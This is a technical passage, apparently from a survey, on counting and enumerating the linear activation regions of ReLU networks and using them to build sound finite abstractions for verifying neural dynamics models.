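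In n dimensions, the same reasoning applies to corners, the points where the borders of n neurons meet. If the first layer has at least n neurons, every region has a corner, and generically 2ⁿ regions meet at each one. There are C(N, n) ≤ Nⁿ/n! ways to choose n neurons. Their borders meet at most once in a single layer but can meet many times in a deep network. With moderate slopes and well-spread biases, though, the average number of meetings per unit volume is at most some constant to the power n. Multiplying these factors gives (cN)ⁿ/n! for another constant c. This sketch ignores regions that extend into the chosen volume without having a corner there.

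The exact theorem, from the paper on activation patterns by Hanin and Rolnick, applies to a feed-forward ReLU network in which no two connections share a weight. They assume four things about its random parameters:

1. The weights have a joint probability density.
2. Any group of biases has a density, given all the weights and the other biases.
3. At every input x, the m-th moment of the gradient of every neuron's weighted sum is at most C_gradᵐ, for every m ≥ 1.
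4. The density of any k biases, given all other parameters, is at most C_biasᵏ.

There are then constants c and δ₀, depending on C_grad and C_bias, such that every cube with sides longer than δ₀ satisfies

average number of activation regions meeting the cube ≤ volume × (cN)ⁿ/n!

whenever N ≥ n. With fewer neurons than inputs, the limit is 2ᴺ per unit volume. The theorem is stated for one output, but a dynamics model with n outputs has the same regions as its hidden layers would have with one, because the output layer contains no ReLU.

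The bound applies to the mean over random networks, so a particular network can exceed it. The constant c also isn't universal. At the usual random initialisation, C_grad depends on the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths, so it stays moderate for wide networks but can be large for deep, narrow ones. Hanin and Rolnick also note that the constants need not stay bounded during training. They conjecture that the average over the whole input space is at most about Nⁿ/n!, the value for a single layer.

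The theorem's condition on shared weights excludes predictions several steps ahead, because a composed network repeats the same weights at every time step. For the tent t, each additional time step doubles the number of pieces. The slope of t has magnitude 2 everywhere, so each step also doubles the magnitude of the composed network's slope, and the third assumption excludes such growth. The slopes of a model that contracts distances do not grow this way.

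### Measured counts

Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, provide the most direct check, because they enumerated every region of small trained networks, including regions that extend to infinity. The networks classified points from three random clusters. Gaines and Bi varied the number of inputs from two to five, the depth from one to four layers and the width from 4 to 16 neurons, and trained networks on five new data sets for each combination.

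The table gives their average counts for layers of 16 neurons. The values in brackets come from the one-layer formula R(N, n), evaluated with the network's total number of neurons.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 4 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 137 (137) | 697 (697) | 2,517 (2,517) | 6,885 (6,885) |
| 2 | 32 | 541 (529) | 5,628 (5,489) | 42,243 (41,449) | 269,000 (243,000) |
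| 3 | 48 | 1,141 (1,177) | 20,000 (18,500) | 223,000 (213,000) | 1.78 million (1.93 million) |
| 4 | 64 | 2,128 (2,081) | 54,900 (43,700) | 624,000 (679,000) | 5.03 million (8.30 million) |

Ten of the twelve counts for networks with more than one layer are within 11% of the formula. The other two, both for four-layer networks, are 26% above the formula with three inputs and 39% below it with five. The worst-case limit for the last entry is 6,885⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁵.

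The table also allows a rough check of the exponent. Going from two layers to four doubles the number of neurons, which should multiply the region count by about 2ⁿ. For two to five inputs, the predicted factors are 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the measured factors are 3.9, 9.8, 14.8 and 18.7. The prediction holds well up to four inputs and fails at five. One possible reason is the bottleneck effect. Regions with fewer than five active neurons in some layer lose dimensions, and this is more likely to matter when n is large relative to the width.

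The bottleneck is clearer in narrow networks. With five inputs and 16 neurons in total, a single layer has 6,885 regions, two layers of eight had 5,803 on average, and four layers of four had 1,207 on average. In these trained networks, dividing the same neurons among more layers lowered the count, the opposite of what the worst case suggests. It also made the count less predictable. The standard deviation for four layers of four was 1,154, almost as large as the mean, whereas the count for a single layer in general position does not vary.

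As the network grows, the shapes of the regions change much less than their number. Gaines and Bi proved that, for almost all weights, the average region has at most 2n neighbours, whatever the network's width and depth. A box in the interior of a grid has exactly 2n neighbours across its faces. Individual activation regions can have many more, up to the number of neurons.

Counting every region becomes impossible even for fairly small networks. Gaines and Bi also trained a network with eight inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons to predict house prices, and they stopped the search after 8 million regions. The formula gives a total of about 1.53 trillion for this network, nearly 200,000 times as many as they visited.

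### Counting on a grid of points

A method that needs less computation is to evaluate the network at many points and count the different activation patterns. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (Dhayalkar, 2025) does this for networks with two inputs, using a uniform grid of 100,000 points in the square [−1, 1]². For four layers of 128 neurons, it reports an average of 7,062.5 patterns and a theoretical limit of 4.36 × 10¹⁵.

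His formula for the limit raises each term C(128, i) to the fourth power and then adds the results. It should add the terms first and raise the sum to the fourth power, which gives 8,257⁴, or about 4.65 × 10¹⁵. He reports that each average comes from five random seeds, but the mean of five whole numbers cannot end in .5, so he seems to have averaged fewer runs. He describes no training, so the networks were probably untrained.

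The count is also too low, because it leaves out any region that contains no grid point. Dhayalkar built a graph that links patterns differing in one neuron. The true graph is connected, because one can get from any region to any other by crossing one border at a time. For this largest network, his graph had 4.4 separate pieces on average, so it was missing regions.

Another reason for the low number is the small square. The one-layer formula predicts about 131,000 regions for 512 neurons, but that count covers the whole plane. For four layers of 16 neurons, Dhayalkar found 145 patterns in the square, while Gaines and Bi found 2,128 regions in the whole plane. The comparison is rough because the networks had different weights, but a grid of 100,000 points should not miss most of the regions of such a small network, so the size of the square probably explains much of the difference. An abstraction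 needs only the regions that meet its domain, so a count over the whole space can overstate the abstraction's size by a large factor.

Even with all these corrections, the formula predicts a typical number of 131,000 regions, about 35 billion times fewer than the limit of 4.65 × 10¹⁵.

### What training does

A network could in principle learn weights that fold the input space, so the number of regions at initialisation might not predict the number after training. Hanin and Rolnick tested this on classifiers of handwritten digits. In the first of their two studies, they counted regions exactly along lines through the origin and a training image. At initialisation the number was very close to N for every architecture. It fell slightly early in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then rose again, and stayed within a small constant factor of its initial value over 20 epochs.

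The distance from a point to the nearest border showed the opposite pattern, growing first and then shrinking, and on average stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N. Regions therefore become thinner in proportion to 1/N as the network grows, at least in the direction of their closest border.

The study of activation patterns counted regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2, where N is the number of neurons. For three layers of 20 neurons, that is 1,800, while the worst-case limit for such a plane is 211³, or about 9.4 million. During training, the count showed the same slight dip and recovery, with no exponential growth. The study also trained networks on corrupted or random data, which a network can fit only by memorising. Memorising should favour a high count, but the number of regions was still typically comparable to its value at initialisation.

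All of this evidence comes from classifiers, and most of it from slices through a 784-dimensional input space. A dynamics model predicts continuous values and has few inputs, so its number of regions could change differently during training. Gaines and Bi's low-dimensional networks are closer in shape to dynamics models, and their region counts after training also agree with the one-layer formula in most cases.

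### Counting exactly is hard

Stargalla and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient general method can count a network's regions exactly, so the exact size of an abstraction is hard to find before building it. Exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. A fast algorithm for it would also give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class #P, such as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. The result holds for all six definitions of a region.

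For networks with two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to decide whether there is more than one linear region, and no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number of regions even to within an exponential factor. Under three of the definitions of a linear region, an algorithm can count the regions using a polynomial amount of memory, but this does not guarantee a polynomial running time.

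These results concern the hardest networks and require the number of inputs to grow. If n is fixed, a single layer has at most about Nⁿ/n! regions, and a program can list them in polynomial time. The same holds for any fixed number of layers, with a larger exponent. For a single layer in general position, the formula gives the number of regions directly. Counting the regions of a single layer is hard only when hyperplanes are parallel or meet in special ways, which almost never happens exactly with trained weights.

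The practical obstacle for a dynamics model is the number of regions. A planner can use R(N, n), with N the total number of neurons, as a first estimate for the whole space. Gaines and Bi's results support this for networks of up to 64 neurons and five inputs, though errors reached 39% for layers of 16 neurons and were larger for narrower layers. Sampling points inside the domain gives a lower bound on the number of regions that matter. Counting regions along a few lines is a quick way to check whether a network has far more borders than its number of neurons would suggest. If both counts are low, one can start the full enumeration, with a cap on the number of regions because none of these checks guarantees the total in advance.

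The estimate R(N, n) also shows which quantity matters most:

| Neurons | 2 state variables | 4 state variables | 6 state variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 529 | 41,449 | 1.15 million |
| 64 | 2,081 | 679,121 | 83 million |
| 128 | 8,257 | 11 million | 5.7 billion |

For a fixed number of state variables n, the number of regions typically grows as a polynomial of degree n in the number of neurons N. Doubling the neurons multiplies the number of regions by about 2ⁿ, regardless of the number of layers. Each additional state variable multiplies it by about N/(n + 1). For a network of 128 neurons, going from two state variables to six turns a partition that a laptop can store into one with billions of cells.

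## How are the regions found, and at what cost?

To use activation regions as cells, a program must list every activation pattern that occurs in the domain. Each pattern gives its region's inequalities, C and d. Testing all 2ᴺ patterns with a linear program (LP) is impractical for all but tiny networks. Exact algorithms avoid most of the impossible patterns in one of two ways. Subdivision cuts the whole domain along one neuron's border after another, while marching starts with one region and crosses its borders to reach the neighbours.

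### Subdivision

The three-neuron example with seven regions has borders on the lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1. The first line cuts the plane in two and the second cuts both halves, which makes four pieces. The third line misses the quadrant where both coordinates are negative and cuts the other three, which makes seven.

A border cuts a piece if the piece has points on both sides of it. *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (Drammis, Berwick and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that stores one known point with each piece. The sign of the neuron's input at that point shows which side the point is on, and one LP searches for a point on the other side. If the LP finds one, the piece splits. Otherwise the program only adds the neuron's state to the pattern.

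Borders in later layers bend, so the program finishes the first layer before starting the second. For each first-layer region, it computes the affine map from x to the second layer's inputs. Inside that region, every second-layer border is a hyperplane, so the program can continue cutting as before.

For a single layer in general position, the region formula gives the number of LPs. Adding the m-th neuron takes one LP for each of the R(m − 1, n) existing pieces, so the total is C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n + 1). With 64 neurons and four state variables, that is 8.3 million LPs, or about 12 per final region. When N is much larger than n, the average per final region is close to N/(n + 1).

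### Cutting edges instead of regions

A program that treats regions one by one repeats much of this work. In n dimensions, an edge inside the domain generally belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ regions, and the program repeats the calculation of where a new border crosses the edge for each of them. With four state variables, it does the same calculation eight times. *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (Berzins, 2023) removes the repetition by storing only vertices and edges.

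In the example network, the first two neurons cut the square with corners (±2, ±2) into regions with nine vertices and twelve edges in total. To add the third neuron, the program evaluates its input x₁ + x₂ − 1 at every vertex. The value is −1 at (0, 0) and 1 at (2, 0), so the neuron's border must cross the edge between them. The input is affine along the edge, so linear interpolation gives the exact crossing point, (1, 0). The input also changes sign along three other edges, at (0, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The program then joins new points that lie on the same face, and the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) becomes the third side of the triangle.

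No step requires solving a linear program. To find which new points share a face, the program labels every vertex and edge with a sign for each neuron, using 0 if the vertex or edge lies on that neuron's border. Changing one 0 in an edge's label to + or − gives the label of a neighbouring face. When a neuron's border cuts a face, it cuts exactly two of that face's edges, so the program can group the cut edges by face instead of comparing all pairs.

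Berzins's method runs entirely on a graphics processor. He reports that it takes seconds on networks whose regions have millions of vertices and edges, and that it is on average 20 times faster than SplineCam, an earlier region-subdivision program that handles only two inputs. He considers the method impractical above eight inputs, even for small networks.

The method outputs vertices and edges, so building an abstraction requires a further step that assembles the regions by replacing the zeros in the labels. This step takes significant extra memory and time. The method also assumes general position, meaning that no existing vertex lies on a border added later. A carrying pair such as ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) breaks this assumption because both neurons have the same border.

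### Sharing the work among processors

Once the first layer's regions are found, each can be cut independently, so different processors can work on different regions. Drammis and colleagues tested this with 99 worker processes on classifiers of handwritten characters. The networks had two hidden layers of 11, 13 or 15 neurons each, and the images had 196, 441 or 784 pixels. The largest runs found over a hundred million regions. For the smallest networks, the parallel program was about a hundred times faster than a serial one, so almost no worker time was wasted.

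Running time grew in proportion to the number of regions, and adding two neurons to each layer multiplied both by about ten. In one network with two layers of 15, a first-layer region took 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 30. Its first layer has up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns, which would take about 390 hours of computing at that average, or four hours on 99 workers. Regions with more active first-layer neurons took longer, as the bottleneck effect would suggest. Drammis and colleagues therefore let each worker fetch a new region whenever it finishes one, instead of dividing the list in advance.

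These networks have a first layer narrower than the input, so nearly every first-layer pattern occurs and the program can try them all. Most dynamics models instead have few state variables and a wide first layer, so hardly any of the possible patterns occur and trying them all would waste nearly all the computation. Drammis and colleagues sketched two algorithms for this case but did not implement them.

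### Marching from region to region

Reachable Polyhedral Marching, the algorithm of Vincent and Schwager, needs no pass through the layers to build up the regions. On the seven-region example, it runs as follows:

1. **Evaluate one point.** At (0.2, 0.2) the pattern is (on, on, off). The point must lie inside a region and not on a border.
2. **Write the half-spaces.** The pattern gives x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, together with C and d.
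3. **Remove redundant inequalities.** To test an inequality a·x ≤ b, the program leaves it out and maximises a·x under the remaining ones. If the maximum is at most b, the inequality follows from the others and the program deletes it. All three sides of the triangle survive.
4. **Cross each facet.** Every surviving inequality describes a facet, a flat side of the region with a neighbour behind it. Switching one neuron at a time gives the neighbours (off, on, off), (on, off, off) and (on, on, on).
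5. **Repeat.** New patterns join a list of regions to visit, and the search ends when the list is empty.

Suppose the search has reached the region (on, off, on), where x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. The last two inequalities imply x₁ ≥ 1, so x₁ ≥ 0 is redundant and the search does not cross x₁ = 0. It therefore never has to test the pattern on the other side, (off, off, on), which is the only impossible pattern of this network.

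The search finds every region because any region can be reached from any other by crossing facets. For an abstraction, the program adds the domain's inequalities to each region and does not cross facets on the domain's boundary. Gaines and Bi use the same kind of search and record which regions share a facet. The links in their graph join neighbouring regions rather than regions the model can move between, so the graph is not a finite abstraction.

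### Which neurons switch at a facet

Step 4 switched only the neuron whose border formed the facet. Gaines and Bi prove that neighbouring regions differ in exactly one neuron for almost all weights. But a real network's weights can be among the exceptions, and then step 4's rule fails.

The seven-region network applied twice in a row is an example. When x₂ > 0 and x₁ − x₂ > 1, all three neurons of the first copy are on. The first copy sends every state in this region to the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, which is the border of the second copy's third neuron. That neuron's input is therefore zero on the whole region, so it counts as off.

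Crossing x₂ = 0 downwards switches off the second neuron of the first copy. The coordinates of f(x) then add up to 1 − x₂ instead of 1. This is greater than 1, so the third neuron of the second copy has to switch on as well. If the program switches only the first copy's neuron, it gets a pattern that requires both x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, which describes a half-line instead of the region below the axis.

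Crossing back above the axis can cause a different error. The two neurons have the same border below the axis, and above it the second copy's neuron has an input of zero again. If the program leaves that neuron on, the resulting inequality is 0 ≥ 0, which every state satisfies, so the program would list the region above the axis a second time under another pattern.

Vincent and Schwager prove a theorem that covers these cases. Let a·x ≤ b be the facet's inequality in the current region, with every inequality scaled so that its coefficient vector has length one.

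- If a neuron's inequality is neither a·x ≤ b nor the trivial 0·x ≤ 0, the neuron keeps its state. Its input is nonzero across the interior of the facet, and because the input is continuous, it has the same sign just beyond.
- If a neuron's inequality is one of those two, then on the other side it must be either the reversed facet, −a·x ≤ −b, or the trivial one. The program chooses the state that makes this true.

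When the new inequality is trivial, either state is valid, and the 2021 conference version by Vincent and Schwager sets the neuron to off. The program must process the layers in order because the states of earlier neurons determine the inequalities of later ones. It needs only one logical check per neuron, so it is fast even with tens of thousands of neurons.

According to the conference version, trivial inequalities are common in practice. This is consistent with Gaines and Bi's result, which excludes special weights. For example, a neuron with zero bias has zero input wherever the whole layer before it is off.

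### Stopping early and storing little

Marching finishes each region before starting the next, so it can check a property in each one and stop at the first violation. Vincent and Schwager compared it with a program that works layer by layer, on networks that issue collision warnings to aircraft. On two networks that violate the property, marching took 0.01 seconds and the other program took 5 to 7 seconds. On two that satisfy it, marching had to visit every region and took about twice as long as the other program (20 and 32 seconds against 9 and 17). A safety proof on a finite abstraction generally resembles the case where the property holds, because it needs every region that trajectories might reach.

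Marching also needs less memory. A program that completes one layer at a time must keep all its polyhedra and matrices in memory, since a later neuron may cut any of the polyhedra. Marching can write each finished region to disk and keep in memory only its activation pattern, one bit per neuron, to recognise the region if the search reaches it again. Gaines and Bi visited 8 million regions in their house-price network, which has 128 neurons and eight inputs. The patterns for these regions take 128 megabytes, while the full lists of inequalities, stored as 64-bit numbers, would take about 74 gigabytes.

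Subdivision can keep these advantages. In Drammis and colleagues' method, each worker stores sign patterns instead of polyhedra and finishes one first-layer region before starting the next. A program built this way could also report a violation before the enumeration ends.

### The cost of one region

Removing redundant inequalities is the most computationally demanding step of marching. For each region, it can require solving one LP for each of the N neurons, with n variables and up to N − 1 inequalities per LP. Most inequalities are redundant because regions have at most 2n neighbours on average.

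A bounding box lets the program remove many redundant inequalities with little computation. The program computes the smallest box around the region, which takes 2n LPs, and then checks each inequality at the corner of the box where that inequality is closest to failing. If the inequality holds there, it holds on the whole box, and the program can delete it without another LP. Vincent and Schwager found that this removes as many as 90% of the redundant inequalities. They also tried ray-shooting, another common shortcut, but it did not help.

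With 64 neurons and four state variables, a region has about eight neighbours, so about 56 of its 64 inequalities are redundant. The box removes up to 50 of the 64. The other 14 inequalities need one LP each and the box itself needs eight, so a region takes about 22 LPs instead of 64. Subdivision still needs fewer, 12 on average for a single layer of this size. These counts ignore the size of the LPs, which are smaller early in a subdivision, when few neurons have cut the domain.

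Measured times per region vary widely. Vincent and Schwager's program took 16 minutes on a 2013 laptop to go through 33,946 regions of a learned oscillator model joined to itself ten times (400 neurons), or 0.03 seconds per region. For their camera-steered aircraft, it took 44 hours on a desktop computer to list 93,298 regions, or 1.7 seconds each. At the slower rate, a million regions would take almost 20 days. Marching can run in parallel, though Vincent and Schwager did not test this.

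### What "exact" means on a computer

These algorithms are exact in that they don't approximate any neuron. They still compute with rounded numbers, and an LP solver accepts answers that violate an inequality by up to a small tolerance, typically about a millionth. These errors matter most where two borders nearly coincide.

Marching depends on recognising which neurons share a border, so the program has to test whether two inequalities are the same, within a numerical tolerance. The region between two nearly identical borders may be thinner than that tolerance, and if the program treats the two borders as one, it skips the region. If rounding makes one border look like two, the program may find a region that does not exist. Rounding also affects trivial inequalities, because coefficients that should be zero may come out as 10⁻¹⁷, and scaling them to length one would turn the rounding error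 into a false border. Vincent and Schwager call it critical to remove numerically duplicate inequalities before the redundancy test. In their plot of the aircraft example, they had to draw some regions as dots because they were too small to show as polygons.

Gaines and Bi try to reduce such errors by loosening the inequality under test instead of leaving it out, but their results suggest that some regions were still missed. A single layer of 16 neurons with five inputs has exactly 6,885 regions when the neurons' borders are in general position, and never more. Their average for such networks is 6,884.87, with a standard deviation of 0.35. At least one search therefore returned too few regions, unless the borders of a trained network happened not to be in general position.

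Berzins checked his program by evaluating the neurons at the vertices where their input should be zero. The largest error was about seven orders of magnitude smaller than the domain. He calls this check necessary but not sufficient, since it cannot detect vertices the program missed.

One missing region is enough to break soundness, because a trajectory can enter the gap and the graph then has no path that follows it. Marching misses a region only if every attempt to enter it from a neighbour fails. If subdivision overlooks a cut, two regions stay joined in one cell and the program applies a single affine map to both. The cells still cover the domain, but the program computes the wrong image for part of that cell.

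Because the network is continuous, the maps on either side of a border agree on it, so using the wrong one within a distance ε of the border causes an error of at most ε times the difference in slope. On the tent network, whose slopes are 1.5 and −1.5, a sliver of width 10⁻⁷ beside the kink gives an error of at most 3 × 10⁻⁷. Given a proven bound on the width of the slivers that the program can miss, one could restore soundness by widening every cell and every image slightly. None of the four enumeration methods discussed here comes with such a bound, and none of the papers describes an implementation in rational arithmetic.

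Rational arithmetic would be another option. Floating-point weights are exact fractions, so a program can compute every inequality without rounding. It can still use a fast, inexact LP solver. For each inequality that the solver reports as redundant, the program can obtain the combination of other inequalities that proves it. In the region (on, off, on), adding x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and −x₂ ≥ 0 gives x₁ ≥ 1, which proves that x₁ ≥ 0 is redundant. Checking such a proof takes only multiplication and addition of fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* uses rational certificates to verify ReLU networks, and the same kind of check would suit region enumeration.

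Only "redundant" results would need a certificate. If the solver wrongly keeps an inequality, the search tries an extra pattern whose polyhedron is empty or flat, and an extra cell does not make the abstraction unsound. The drawback is that the fractions gain digits with depth, because each layer multiplies by another weight matrix, and a network composed over many time steps is very deep.

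## How do regions become the states of a sound finite model?

Enumeration produces a list in which entry i holds the inequalities Aᵢx ≤ bᵢ of an activation region Pᵢ, along with the matrix Cᵢ and vector dᵢ for which f(x) = Cᵢx + dᵢ on Pᵢ. The list describes a piecewise-affine (PWA) map, a function that is affine on each of finitely many polyhedra. *Model Checking Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems* (Yordanov, Batt and Belta, 2007) gives a method for turning such a map into a finite abstraction and tests it on a model of two genes that switch each other off. The same construction works for activation regions, although ReLU networks often violate two of its assumptions.

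### The domain and the specification

Many activation regions are unbounded, so the construction starts with a polytope X, usually a box, that contains every state of interest, and keeps only the part of each region inside X.

The model may still send a state in X to a state outside it. Yordanov, Batt and Belta assume that this never happens, but for a trained network it has to be checked. If X is a box, the check takes 2n LPs per cell, which maximise and minimise each coordinate of Cᵢx + dᵢ over Pᵢ. A cell whose extremes exceed the limits of X gets an arrow to the unsafe outside node that Reed and colleagues use. Without that arrow, the graph would be unsound. If no cell needs one, no trajectory leaves X. The seven-region network passes this test on the square with corners (±2, ±2).

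The next step cuts the cells along the borders of every set that the specification names, such as the unsafe set and the goal. Suppose the unsafe set of the tent network is [0.8, 1]. Its regions L = [0, 0.5] and R = [0.5, 1] give a graph in which L has an arrow to R. Since R overlaps the unsafe set, the search reports a violation. Cutting R at 0.8 gives three cells:

| Cell | Image | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|
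| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.75] | [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.8] |
| [0.5, 0.8] | [0.3, 0.75] | [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.8] |
| [0.8, 1] | [0, 0.3] | [0, 0.5] |

No arrow leads to [0.8, 1], so the graph proves that no trajectory starting below 0.8 becomes unsafe. The interval-arithmetic grid used five boxes and still produced a false violation.

In higher dimensions, the part of a cell outside an unsafe polytope is generally not convex. If the polytope has m inequalities, a program can slice the cell into at most m + 1 convex pieces. One piece satisfies all the inequalities, and the k-th remaining piece satisfies the first k − 1 inequalities and violates the k-th. Yordanov, Batt and Belta instead make a cell for every combination of satisfied and violated inequalities that occurs. For a rectangle inside a two-dimensional region, slicing gives five pieces and their method gives nine. Every piece keeps the C and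 d of its region.

### One linear program per arrow

The graph has an arrow from Pᵢ to Pⱼ exactly when some x in Pᵢ has Cᵢx + dᵢ in Pⱼ. Written out, x must satisfy

Aᵢx ≤ bᵢ and AⱼCᵢx ≤ bⱼ − Aⱼdᵢ.

An LP solver decides whether such an x exists. The unknowns are the n state variables, and two cells with 2n facets each give 4n inequalities.

The second group of inequalities describes the states that the i-th affine map sends into Pⱼ. The test therefore checks whether Pᵢ intersects the preimage Pre(Pⱼ), the set of states that the model sends into Pⱼ in one step. Yordanov, Batt and Belta compute this set by applying the inverse of Cᵢ to the corners of Pⱼ, so they assume every Cᵢ is invertible. They consider this a mild restriction because physical dynamics are usually invertible. The assumption fails for ReLU networks whenever too few neurons are on in some layer, and four of the seven maps in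 the seven-region example are singular. The inequality form, which Vincent and Schwager use for preimages, needs no inverse.

When the LP has a solution, the solver returns a state x that makes the move. The graph therefore has no false one-step moves, whereas a graph built from enclosures of boxes can have them.

The graph is also sound. The cells cover X, so any x in X lies in some Pᵢ, its successor lies in some Pⱼ or outside X, and the corresponding test finds the move. The guarantee extends beyond safety to claims in linear temporal logic, a formal language that describes sequences with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". If such a claim holds on every path through the graph, it holds on every trajectory.

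The converse does not hold. Yang and colleagues check that some path leads to a given cell, but that path may be spurious. Even if every arrow in a path is exact, only a path with a single arrow is sure to be real.

### Avoiding most of the tests

Testing every ordered pair of K cells, including each cell with itself, takes K² LPs. Vincent and Schwager's model of a camera-steered aircraft has 93,298 regions, so it would need 8.7 billion LPs, which would take about 100 days even at a millisecond each.

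Fewer pairs of regions need checking for transitions in continuous time than in discrete time. *Neural Abstractions* (2023) uses the activation regions of a ReLU network as the modes of a continuous-time model. Its states move without jumping, so direct transitions occur only between regions that share a facet. To save time, the implementation links any two regions that share a vertex, which adds some false transitions. In discrete time, a state can jump over neighbouring regions, so pairs of distant regions need checking too.

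Bounding boxes rule out most of the pairs. For each cell, the program computes the smallest box around Pᵢ and the smallest box around its image, which takes 4n LPs. If the image box of Pᵢ doesn't overlap the box of Pⱼ, there can be no arrow from Pᵢ to Pⱼ, and the program skips the LP for that pair. For the aircraft, computing the boxes takes about 750,000 LPs. A spatial index, which sorts boxes by position, finds the overlapping pairs without checking every pair.

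Boxes fit thin, slanted images poorly. In the seven-region network, the image of the region (on, on, on) is a diagonal line segment. The box around it overlaps all seven cells, but the segment misses the quadrant (off, off, off), so the LP has to reject that pair.

A program can also follow the image from cell to cell. The image of a polytope under an affine map is convex, so the closed cells it touches are connected through shared facets. The program picks a point x in Pᵢ and computes the activation pattern at f(x), which identifies a first successor without an LP. It then tests the neighbours of each successor it finds and does not continue past cells that the image misses. The number of LPs then depends on the number of arrows and on how many neighbours the successors have, not on K².

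### Shared borders

Closed cells add extra transitions wherever a cell's image only touches another cell's border, and open cells can miss transitions there. Half-open cells avoid both problems because counting a neuron with zero input as off puts each state in exactly one cell.

On the seven-region network, restricted to the square with corners (±2, ±2), the choice changes the graph completely:

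| Cells | Arrows | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 37 | yes |
| Half-open | 13 | yes |
| Open | 3 | no |

The quadrant (off, off, off) explains some of the difference. All its states move to the origin, which belongs to that quadrant under the half-open rule. Its only arrow therefore leads back to itself, which proves that trajectories never leave it. With closed cells, the origin also lies in the triangle and two other regions, and the triangle touches all seven, so the closed graph has paths from the quadrant to every region.

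Yordanov, Batt and Belta use open cells and ignore the borders, because borders have no volume and no instrument can detect an exact equality. Ignoring them is reasonable if every Cᵢ is invertible, since then only a set of states without volume can land on a border. But a singular Cᵢ can send a whole region onto a border. In the example, four of the seven open cells have no arrows, although the model gives every state in them a next state.

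Half-open cells still need only one LP per test. The program adds a variable t to every strict inequality, replacing a·x < b with a·x + t ≤ b, and maximises t. The half-open sets meet exactly when the maximum is above zero. However, a floating-point solver cannot reliably distinguish a maximum of zero from one of 10⁻⁹. To stay sound, the program draws the arrow in such doubtful cases, which brings back the arrows of the closed cells, unless it settles them in rational arithmetic. This rarely matters with trained weights, because an image seldom ends exactly on a border, but a model that clips a state at a physical limit can place whole regions on one.

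### Exact arrows do not make exact paths

In the uncut tent network, L and R have all four possible arrows, and each is real. The state 0.2 moves to 0.3 (L to L), 0.4 moves to 0.6 (L to R), 0.9 moves to 0.15 (R to L) and 0.6 stays where it is (R to R). The graph therefore allows every sequence of the two cells, including L, R, L, L. No trajectory follows that sequence:

1. A state x₀ in L moves to x₁ = 1.5x₀, which is at most 0.75.
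2. If x₁ is in R, it moves to x₂ = 1.5 − 1.5x₁, which is at least 1.5 − 1.125 = 0.375.
3. If x₂ is in L, it moves to x₃ = 1.5x₂, which is at least 0.5625 and so lies outside L.

The arrow from L to L applies only to states up to 1/3, but a trajectory that goes from L through R returns to L at 0.375 or above. The graph does not record where in the cell a trajectory is, so it allows the path L, R, L, L, which no trajectory follows. Checking longer stretches does not by itself remove the problem, because some trajectories follow L, R, L (0.5, 0.75, 0.375) and others follow R, L, L (0.9, 0.15, 0.225), even though the two stretches cannot be joined.

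Spurious paths soon outnumber real ones. The model can follow 14 of the 16 sequences of four cells and 24 of the 32 sequences of five. As sequences get longer, each added cell multiplies the number of real sequences by about 1.5, the steepness of the tent, but doubles the number of paths in the graph. At 20 cells, about one path in a hundred is real.

A sound graph may be too coarse to prove a true property, as Belta describes in the lecture slides *Formal Verification and Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*. The usual remedy is to split cells.

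Pola and Di Benedetto (2012), in *Symbolic Models and Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems*, prove that the distance from the PWA system to its finite model is at most the diameter of the largest cell. This distance measures how closely some path in the graph can follow each trajectory, so the bound does not limit how far a spurious path can stray from every trajectory. Activation regions also vary greatly in size, and a single large region can make the bound too weak to use.

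### Loops that a trajectory must leave

Yang and colleagues use sampled trajectories to decide which arrows from a cell to itself they can delete. When the affine map is known, a proof can replace the samples. Yordanov, Tůmová and colleagues (2012), in *Temporal Logic Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems*, give a test for loops that no trajectory can follow forever. Without control inputs, the test uses one more LP to check whether the closed cell contains a fixed point, a state with Cx + d = x.

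If the cell contains no fixed point, the displacements (C − I)x + d over all x in the cell form a polytope that does not contain zero. There is then a direction in which every state in the cell moves by at least a fixed positive amount per step, and since the cell is bounded, every trajectory must eventually leave it. Suppose a specification cuts the tent's left cell at 0.1. The resulting cell [0.1, 0.5] has an arrow to itself, but each state x in it moves right by 0.5x, which is at least 0.05. The cell is 0.4 wide, so every trajectory has left it by the ninth step.

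The arrow stays in the graph because a trajectory can take single steps inside the cell, but the search may rule out paths that repeat it forever. This helps prove that a trajectory eventually reaches a goal, which the loops in Reed and colleagues' example prevented. The test covers only loops of one cell. Yordanov and colleagues (2012) do not handle longer cycles, which they consider computationally hard and useful only in special cases.

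### Control inputs

With a control input u, the regions in the joint space of states and inputs may not divide the states at all. For example, if f(x, u) = ReLU(x + u), with x in [0, 1] and u in [−1, 1], the border between the neuron's two regions is the line x + u = 0. Every state is on the "on" side for some inputs and on the "off" side for others, so both regions project onto the whole interval [0, 1], and the state cells have to be chosen separately.

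Which arrows the graph needs depends on who controls u. If u is an outside influence that can take any permitted value, the graph needs an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first cell and some permitted u lead to the second. The test is the same LP with u as an extra variable, solved once for each joint region that overlaps the first cell.

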